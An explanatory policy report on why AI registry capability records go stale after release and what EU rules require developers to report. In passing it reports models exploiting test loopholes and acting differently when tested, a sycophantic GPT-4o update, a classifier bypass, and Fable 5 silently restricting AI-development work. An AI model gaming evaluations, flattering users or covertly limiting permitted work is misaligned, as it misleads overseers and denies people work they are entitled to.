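# Keeping regulatory records of AI capability accurate as deployed systems change

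## What is a capability record, and why does it go out of date?

An AI registry is an official list of AI models or systems, public or confidential, that a regulator keeps or can inspect. An entry normally gives the developer, the product and its purpose. It may also include a capability record, which describes what the model or system can do and how its abilities were measured. For example, a developer might register an office assistant with scores from tests of question answering, coding and computer security. At registration, the assistant can only reply to the user in text. Three months later the developer turns on web browsing and lets the assistant run the code it writes, but nobody updates the entry. A regulator who looks it up finds the old scores and has no reason to think that the assistant can open web pages or run programs.

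Registries differ a good deal in how much of this they include. New York City's, which began with a mayoral order in 2019, gave little more than the name, purpose and function of the algorithmic tools that city agencies used. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller record for the most advanced models, including the developer's test results and how the developer obtained them. Canada's federal register emphasizes what systems can do, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) found that many of its descriptions omit uncertainty. Such entries are hard to correct because, without a record of how sure the writers were and on what grounds, nobody can later identify the fact that proved an entry wrong.

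### Models, versions and configurations

A model is a trained network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to a given input. A model version is one particular set of weights. If the developer trains the assistant's model for another week on new data, the result is a new version, even if the brand name stays the same. "GPT-3", for example, covered eight models when OpenAI published it and, by McKernon and colleagues' count, at least fifty by September 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a snapshot identifier, which belongs to one unchanging version, from an alias, which a provider can point at whatever version it currently recommends. DeepSeek has moved its alias "deepseek-chat" through several versions since May 2024, so an entry that gives only that alias doesn't identify a particular version.

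Users interact with a deployed configuration, which consists of a model version together with its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything), tools, scaffolding, inference budget and safeguards. In the opening case, the configuration changed but the weights did not. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues draw the same distinction between model and system in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. In their example, a model has no skill at cyberattacks, but the system may gain some if a developer puts the manual for attack software into its system prompt. The EU's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), uses the word "version" more loosely and applies it to copies of one model that differ only in their tools or safeguards. Anyone filling in a registry form therefore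 needs to know which sense of "version" the form uses.

Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and work in many steps. A simple scaffold for a coding assistant gives the model a bug report, runs the model's fix, returns the error message, and repeats until the program works. This term is also used inconsistently. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), researchers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same thing. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on particle physics, uses "scaffolding" for the prompt text, data and worked recipes that an agent receives at the start of a task. The phrase "tested with scaffolding" is therefore almost useless in an official record.

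Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data, by its developer or someone else, and it produces a new model version. A law firm might, for example, fine-tune a model on its own contracts. The inference budget is the computation a model may spend on a task while someone is using it. Raising that budget, such as from ten seconds of work on a problem to ten minutes, can raise the model's score without changing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from computation during use and from training after the main training run, and less from size, so a registry that tracks only size will miss much of them.

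Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. One tester might ask a chemistry question once, in a clumsy format, and record a refusal as a failure. Another might rewrite the prompt, allow more reasoning, supply a calculator, and get the right answer from the same weights. Poor elicitation usually understates what a model can do, but testers can also overstate it by tuning their prompts on the questions used for the final score.

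### Capability, propensity and affordance

Suppose someone asks the office assistant to write a fraudulent email to a company's accounts department. The assistant can write one, which is a capability, but it usually declines, which is a propensity, or tendency. It also has no mail account to send the email from, which would be an affordance, something in the system's surroundings that lets it act on the world. Each of these can change without the others changing.

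Sharkey and colleagues divide capability further. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do in any surroundings. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with its current access, and its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with any further access it could get from there. In their example, a system may be absolutely capable of browsing the web but not contextually capable of it without an internet connection. Reachable capabilities are hard to record because a single permission can give a system abilities that nobody listed. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can do so once it has a browser, because it can find an online calculator.

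The office assistant's weights and absolute capability haven't changed, so its developer could correctly argue that its entry is still accurate. But the entry is of little use to a regulator who wants to know what the product can do on a customer's computer.

Propensities need different measurement. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance that a system succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

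where θ is its ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that too much of a tendency can do as much damage as too little, and they multiply two such curves:

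P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the system does well, and A scales the peak to 1. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a timid system that picks the first and a reckless one that picks the third both choose badly.

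The team pushed six families of language models in either direction along such scales and measured how far each moved. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and the questions were deliberately easy, so the result does not carry over directly to deception or sabotage. The result is encouraging for measurement, but because the tendencies can be shifted, a record of them could go out of date. The follow-up *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) shifts models along the scale using system prompts, which a provider can edit in an afternoon.

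Affordances are the easiest to record, as a list of tools and permissions, though the list can include only those the developer controls. Capabilities can be recorded as test results. Propensities are the hardest to record. A figure for how often the assistant refuses a harmful request applies only to one full deployed configuration on one date, so the entry must specify both.

### A score is a measurement under stated conditions

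*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which only the scaffold changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.667 on a set of retail tasks with one scaffold and 0.400 with another. The set was small, with each task worth about 0.067, so the difference comes to four tasks and its exact size is not very reliable. But all three models tested did worst with the same scaffold, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

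The scoring rule can matter even more. Some tests give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 30% of single attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Either figure could accurately be reported as the model's success rate, depending on the scoring rule.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out what government AI institutes from ten jurisdictions have agreed testers should record. The list includes the model version, the exact test code, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the scoring method, whether the safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model. The host matters because the same model can have materially different abilities on two hosts if one of them limits how much text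 the model can take in or compresses its weights to save money.

Without these details, nobody can check the entry later. If a regulator retests the assistant after a year and gets 80% where the registry has 67%, the two scores alone won't show whether the model improved or the regulator's staff tried harder than the developer's.

Even a full list of conditions may not be enough. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, runs every model in one plain scaffold. It avoids the scaffolds of commercial products because companies change them between releases, which makes scores impossible to reproduce. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, by contrast, asks developers to test with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect in actual use. A registry with enough resources should ask for both scores and label them, since the one from a neutral scaffold stays reproducible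 longer and the one from the real product is closer to what users get.

### Three ways an entry becomes false

A record most obviously goes out of date when the product changes. Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes by where they happen. Some alter the model's weights. Others alter the system around the weights, such as prompts, safety filters, tools, inference budgets, or the routing that decides which model answers a request. Still others affect only the interface, as when one model behaves differently in a chatbot than through the programmers' interface. A "silent update" is any such change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules focus mainly on the weights, although many changes happen in the system around them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards, the public descriptions of AI products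 that developers publish, also cover the underlying model and little else.

Weights may also become harder to track. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers models that would keep learning from each user after release. No laboratory had released a general-purpose model of this kind when the article appeared in December 2025. If one did, there would be at least as many versions of the model as users, and an audit done before release would soon be out of date for all of them.

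An entry can also become inaccurate when the product stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, a customer might connect the assistant to the payroll system, a hobbyist might publish a better scaffold for the same model, or a large website might start blocking automated visitors, making the assistant worse at research. A log of the developer's updates would not include these changes. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that results for agents are highly sensitive to the versions of their tools and to drift in the environment they work in.

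The test behind an entry may also have been poor from the start or become less useful since. The questions may have been in the training data. The model may have found a loophole, such as an answer file left in the test environment. It may also have behaved differently because something in the prompt revealed that it was being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Relying on a single benchmark is another weakness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* put the reliability of a ranking from one benchmark at about 0.44, and at 0.75 when the same number of tasks came from nine benchmarks. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the top, so the figure in the entry is still correct but no longer separates one from another. Reporting product changes diligently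 does not fix a bad test, so someone has to run a better one.

### Who relies on the record

Regulators use capability records to decide which products need attention. If an entry understates what a system can do, as in the opening case, regulators overlook a dangerous product. An overstatement leads inspectors to spend their limited time on the wrong company, which also pays for safeguards it does not need.

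Overstated capability is the familiar problem for buyers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the people who use test reports. A hospital that trusts an inflated score may buy a tool that fails on its patients' records. A score that is too low can do more harm than leading the hospital to pass over a good tool. The hospital might put an assistant on its internal network believing that it cannot run code, when in fact it can.

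Incident investigators need a system's entry as it stood on the day of the incident. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer's report of a serious incident names the model involved and analyses the outputs, inputs and failed safeguards behind the harm. An investigator may rule out the system as a cause if the entry understates its abilities, or, if the entry overstates them, blame a system that could not have caused the harm and leave the real fault in place. Overwriting old entries is nearly as bad for investigators as never updating them.

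Downstream developers, who build their own products on someone else's model, pass on errors in its capability record. The transparency chapter of the EU *Code of Practice* (2025) recognises that they need a good understanding of a model's capabilities both to build on it and to meet their own legal obligations. They leave out safeguards when the record understates those capabilities, and promise customers things the product cannot do when it overstates them. Either error may also end up in their own filings. The model's developer cannot avoid these problems by rounding every score up for safety, because the inflated scores that make a regulator cautious also mislead buyers.

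Other fields have the same problem. Medical device regulators clear devices whose software the manufacturer will keep revising. Vehicle authorities certify a type of car once, and manufacturers then update the software in cars already on the road. Software companies sell programs that contain components made by others, any of which may change with the next update.

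## How much can a system's capability change after release?

How often a regulator should revisit a capability record depends on how much the system's scores can change after release and who can change them. In published measurements, the changes range from almost nothing to more than a doubling of the score. People other than the developer can also cause them.

### Developer updates

A developer's update usually combines further training with changes to the surrounding software. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both. The score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which sets AI agents real freelance projects, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a robotics simulation, but only from 65.6% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These gains differed too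 much for anyone to correct the regulatory entry for Fable 5.1 by adding a fixed percentage to every score.

A new version number can alert a registrar to a change, but many updates come without one. For *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, studied 143 changelogs, the notes in which developers announce changes, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk and that only 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. Updated models also scored higher than their first releases, by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3%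 on mathematical reasoning.

The 61.1% rests on the authors' judgement about types of update, and nobody measured the risk of each one. An update could qualify because it added a feature, as when Mistral gave its chatbot web search, or because it brought a model to a new platform, as when Google launched its Gemini app on iPhones. Launching on a new platform gives more people access to a model without making it more capable. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 143 changelogs, so the authors were probably counting something else, such as the individual changes in them. They also don't say whether the benchmark gains are percentage points or relative increases. The study supports the claim that unglamorous updates often matter, and its authors use it to argue for checks in proportion to the change, but readers shouldn't rely much on the exact share.

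Newer counts measure what providers disclose, not risk. By August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall had traced ten documented releases in nineteen months behind the alias "deepseek-chat", about one every two months. Eight of the nine providers they examined keep a public changelog, but these changelogs cover launches and prices much better than changes in how an existing model behaves. Only two providers flag the changes that matter for safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses. Any count based on changelogs, including The Future Society's, will therefore miss some of the updates that a regulator most needs to know about.

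### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs only a fairly small set of chosen examples, so it costs far less than the original training. The standard estimates are from 2023, when Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed what they called post-training enhancements. These included fine-tuning, prompting methods and scaffolds. Since each had its own benchmark, the team converted the improvements into a common unit. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computation C does as well, once enhanced, as a plain model trained with C′. The compute-equivalent gain is then

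CEG = C′ / C

so a gain of 5 means that the developer would otherwise have needed five times the training computation. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, which puts Toolformer's gain above 20, and the fine-tuning cost about 0.1% of Toolformer's original training.

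Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, meaning that they improved performance as much as using more than five times the training computation would. The individual estimates are rough because the team derived them from other papers' results instead of running its own experiments. They also describe models far weaker than today's. The gains varied by task. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the computation on tests of following instructions, but it produced no gain on many other language tests. A regulator who repeated only those other tests would have concluded that the model hadn't changed.

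The costs matter as much to a registry as the gains do. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training computation and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be about $500,000 and 0.01% about $5,000. Many organisations can afford $5,000, and if a model's weights are public, they can fine-tune it without the developer knowing.

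### Tools and scaffolding

Without tools, a model can answer only from what it learned in training. A search engine lets it look things up, and running code lets it calculate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, so the model with the lower starting score gained more than twice as many points.

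Neither gain comes purely from tools. In the run with tools, Mythos Preview could also work through up to 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by condensing its notes as it went. The answers to a public test may also be online, where a model with web search could find them. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had a second model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site.

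Extra tools can also make an agent perform worse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. A registrar who read in a log that thirteen tools had been removed would probably guess that the system had become less capable.

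Scaffolds differ in what text they show the model at each step and in what they do when something fails. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after an automated process rewrote its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues collected both results from other sources.

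The widest range comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the public leaderboard in nine different scaffolds. It solved 168 problems (33.6%) in the worst and 317 (63.4%) in the best. That gap is 29.8 percentage points, while the leaderboard's top thirty entries all fall within 8.8 points of each other. This was not a controlled experiment, since different teams submitted the entries at different times and some surely worked harder than others. But even a registry entry naming both the model and the scaffold could still have been wrong by 116 problems, because a single scaffold, epam-ai-run, appears three times with the same model and scores of 198, 277 and 314.

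A regulator also could not apply a standard correction for each scaffold, because a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. Epam-ai-run did better than Agentless, another scaffold, with one model and worse with a different one.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has evidence that the model matters more. Across many benchmarks, and after allowing for their difficulty, it found a gap of 0.451 on the raw score scale between the best and worst models, and 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds. The two findings may not conflict, because the relative importance of model and scaffold depends on how much the models differ, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to similar ones. A registry follows one product over time, often with the same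 model inside, so the scaffold's effect is more relevant to it. The Harbor figures suggest that swapping one good scaffold for another will usually change an average score by less than ten points, though scores on single benchmarks can change much more.

A system's capabilities can also change while its overall score stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that scaffolds often affect which tasks a model solves without changing the total. A model might solve 60 of 100 problems with each of two scaffolds, for instance, but not the same 60. If only the second set includes breaking into a server, the equal scores would not reveal the added risk.

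### Inference budget

A model with a larger inference budget can check its work, abandon a bad approach and start again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used the same scaffold for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and raised the token limit well beyond what published tests normally allow.

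| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

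The gains were small for different reasons. Testers already give models large computation budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the last increase added little. On HealthBench, increasing the budget more than 600-fold made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model has no such check on its medical advice.

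The test conditions were generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a question and got credit if any of them was right. In half the runs, the testers also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and gains varied so much between models that the spread around both large averages is nearly as big as the averages.

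AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how extra computation affects a model's time horizon in computer security, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones did, so tests using a token limit that was adequate for last year's model may badly understate what this year's can do.

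The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any token budget. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation during use to match the model with more training. This helps regulators because testers can look for the point where performance levels off and record it.

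Few published scores come with a curve showing how the score changes with the token budget, and falling prices make larger budgets affordable. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did, so the same money buys 25% more tokens. A score measured at the budget a typical user can afford will become outdated as the price falls, even if the developer changes nothing else.

### Safeguards

Safeguards limit which of a model's abilities a user can reach. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for risky requests in fields such as biology and computer security. When a classifier fires, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable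 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would fire in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic then changed which requests were blocked twice in two months. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the computer security safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, which at launch had blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%. The product was called Fable 5 throughout. A clinic that tried it on laboratory results in June would often have been testing the weaker Opus 4.8 without meaning to.

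Average scores barely reflect any of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model. On a test of scientific computing, they scored 74.6% and 75.3%. They differ mainly in the fields that the safeguards cover. For computer security, Anthropic's table has only the Mythos score, 76.3% on one benchmark. A capability record should have both scores, because a regulator worried about someone getting past the safeguards needs the Mythos score, while a company deciding whether to buy Fable for its security team needs the Fable one.

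Some limits are hard to see from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 restricted work on developing advanced language models without telling the user when it did so. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after complaints it apologised and made the restriction visible. It also revised the model's *System Card* (2026). According to a changelog dated two days after release, the previous text described the initial version of those safeguards.

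### Losses, real and apparent

Updates can make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or far too eager to agree with its users. The Future Society recounts a CNN report of a user who said they had stopped taking their medication, to which ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." The update changed the model's propensities, but presumably not its ability to explain why stopping medication suddenly is dangerous. An entry made up of coding and mathematics scores could have stayed accurate throughout. An entry that covered propensities would have needed two corrections, one after the update and one after its withdrawal.

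An earlier dispute about ChatGPT was over whether the model had lost ability or only changed its behaviour. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. On one task, deciding whether a number is prime, the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime. By their account, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the score fell because the model's default guess had changed. The score on a coding task also fell, because the June version put formatting marks around its programs and the researchers' software could not run them, even when the code was right.

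Chen's team later added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would give. They attribute part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. That fits the reply fairly well, since a model that skips the reasoning steps under one prompt may still follow them under another. Abraham and Bucknall cite the study as evidence of behavioural drift, which is a safer reading than lost capability. Customers whose software relied on the old prompts got worse results either way. A registry that keeps the original prompts can help distinguish changed behaviour from lost capability to some extent, because a tester can rerun the prompts and then try to improve them. If better prompts restore the score, the behaviour has changed but the capability is still there.

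Faults in the machines that run a model can also lower its quality. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three such faults, which had degraded Claude's answers on and off since August. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Anthropic said its own evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting. Hosts that compress a model's weights cause a more lasting difference. Of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses how precisely it stores the weights.

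### When the test wears out

An entry can lose its value even when the product hasn't changed. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell whether an old score is too high or too low without checking the individual problems.

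The leading systems had also become hard to tell apart. On the leaderboard that Liu and colleagues studied, the top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 problems. All of the top ten had solved the same 285 problems and none had solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 could separate them. Among the top thirty, no entry was far enough ahead of the next to rule out chance. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the leaders did better on older problems, which have had longer to leak into training data. They attribute the narrow gaps to the best systems now mostly solving the same problems.

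Other benchmarks are already saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A later model could be much better at attacking software and still score 100% on ExploitBench.

The obvious remedy is to switch to a harder test, but then the old and new entries are comparable only if someone also runs the old model on the new test, which requires that the old model still be available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, and Amazon's cloud service listed it only until September 10. Once the last host switches a model off, only someone who kept the weights can test it again.

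## What must AI developers already report when a system changes?

Rules in the EU, California and China already require developers to file something when a product changes, and New York's will from January 2027. The records range from detailed test results to little more than a company's name and address. In most cases, the developer decides whether a change is big enough to report. Once a model is retired, a regulator may have only what the developer filed while the model was running.

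### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. A company that signs must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model that carries systemic risk. It must normally give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market.

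The developer's report contains a fuller capability record than any other current filing described here. The developer describes the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, lists the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ, and supplies the system prompt. It also includes every test result that helps explain the systemic risks, along with how testers ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. For each relevant test, it must provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can see, for instance, whether a model got a chemistry question wrong or refused to answer it. The developer must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the abilities of future versions may differ.

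The developer also has to explain why it considers the systemic risk acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The maker of the office assistant might argue that its model cannot break into a company network without an expert's help. It would then state that the argument would fail if a scaffold removed the need for the expert. Developers therefore write some of their own update triggers in advance, and the AI Office can later check whether any of them has occurred.

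Under Measure 7.6 of the code, a developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further post-training, more tools or more computation during use.
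- The model's uses, or the systems that contain it, have changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the original tests, or testing methods have improved materially.

This broad list would cover the office assistant's new web browser, many customers connecting the assistant to their payroll systems, and a benchmark that turns out to have faulty tests, as SWE-bench Verified did. It even covers an accident at a competitor with a similar model.

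The weak point in Measure 7.6 is the word "materially", which it does not quantify. Suppose a developer considers the risk acceptable as long as its model solves fewer than 40 of 100 hacking exercises, and it reports a score of 15. An update then raises the score to 25. The reported score is now badly wrong, but the argument for releasing the model still holds. The code tells developers to build in a safety margin for such later improvements, and for the chance that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. A cautious company would treat the ten-point rise as material and update its report, but another could reasonably argue that its safety margin already covers the change.

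### When the AI Office sees the change

When the developer makes the change, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. It may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. For changes it discovers, such as a better scaffold that a hobbyist published, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

The developer must give the AI Office access to the finished report within five business days of a "confirmed" update, meaning one that has passed the company's own approval process. A company could approve an update on Monday, release the new version of its system on Tuesday and give the Office access the following Monday.

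The gap can be longer if the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith. The company may then send the report or update up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report must include the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the description of the model's capabilities or the test results. So for about three weeks after a launch, the Office may have a developer's argument that a model is safe without the test results that support it.

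For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every systemic risk identified. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what the developer revised and why, so an incident investigator can work out what the report contained on a given day.

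Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

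Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. The Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Developers must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. A hospital choosing an AI assistant may therefore never see the figures the Office has.

The code has no penalties of its own, but under the AI Act the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

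### Cheaper tests between reports

A developer that edits a system prompt every week can't carry out a full risk assessment each time. Measure 1.2 of the code therefore requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Developers choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, training computation, stage of development, user access, inference budget or affordances. They must describe and justify their choices in a separate document, the Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they manage systemic risk across their models.

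The developer of the office assistant might run 200 automated security tasks every month, before each new tool goes live, and whenever it doubles the computation that users can spend on a task. If the score stays about the same, the developer doesn't have to do anything more. If the score jumps, the developer has to test more widely or start a full assessment, and may then have to update the Model Report.

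These quick tests don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, which include rules on elicitation. That makes them cheaper to run but more likely to miss capabilities. A quick security test with a low token limit would have missed most of what AISI found with a high one. A crude test can still be good at detecting change if the developer runs it the same way every time. If a score moves from 20% to 35% under fixed conditions, something has changed, even if neither figure is close to the model's real ability.

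The AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations, but it doesn't automatically receive each result. The developer must keep the description up to date and retain it for at least ten years after the model's release. A regulator who suspects an entry is wrong could therefore ask for the monthly scores and look for the month when they changed. The code separately gives outside evaluators access to models after release.

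### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but he considers them less simple than the title suggests.

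According to Mätzler, the Office was very cooperative until August. Now it expects providers to have worked out whether the rules on general-purpose models and systemic risk apply to them, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties.

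These questions are about whether the paperwork exists, which has to be settled before anyone can check whether it is current. They are not evidence that the update rules work. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. The channel for downstream providers could help find outdated records, because a company that runs the same prompts through a model every day may notice a change in behaviour long before any official does.

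### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act's other record is a database of AI systems, most of which are built for a particular use. Article 49 requires a company to register a system before putting it on the market for a "high-risk" use, such as grading students or managing workers. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026), an annotated text of the rule that sets up the database, most of the information will be open to the public. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

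Annex VIII of the Act lists the information that providers must submit and that must be "thereafter kept up to date" (SpringLex, *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). The list includes the provider's name and address, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, its status, the countries where it is available, and any certificates. The Annex has no field for test scores and sets no deadline in days for corrections.

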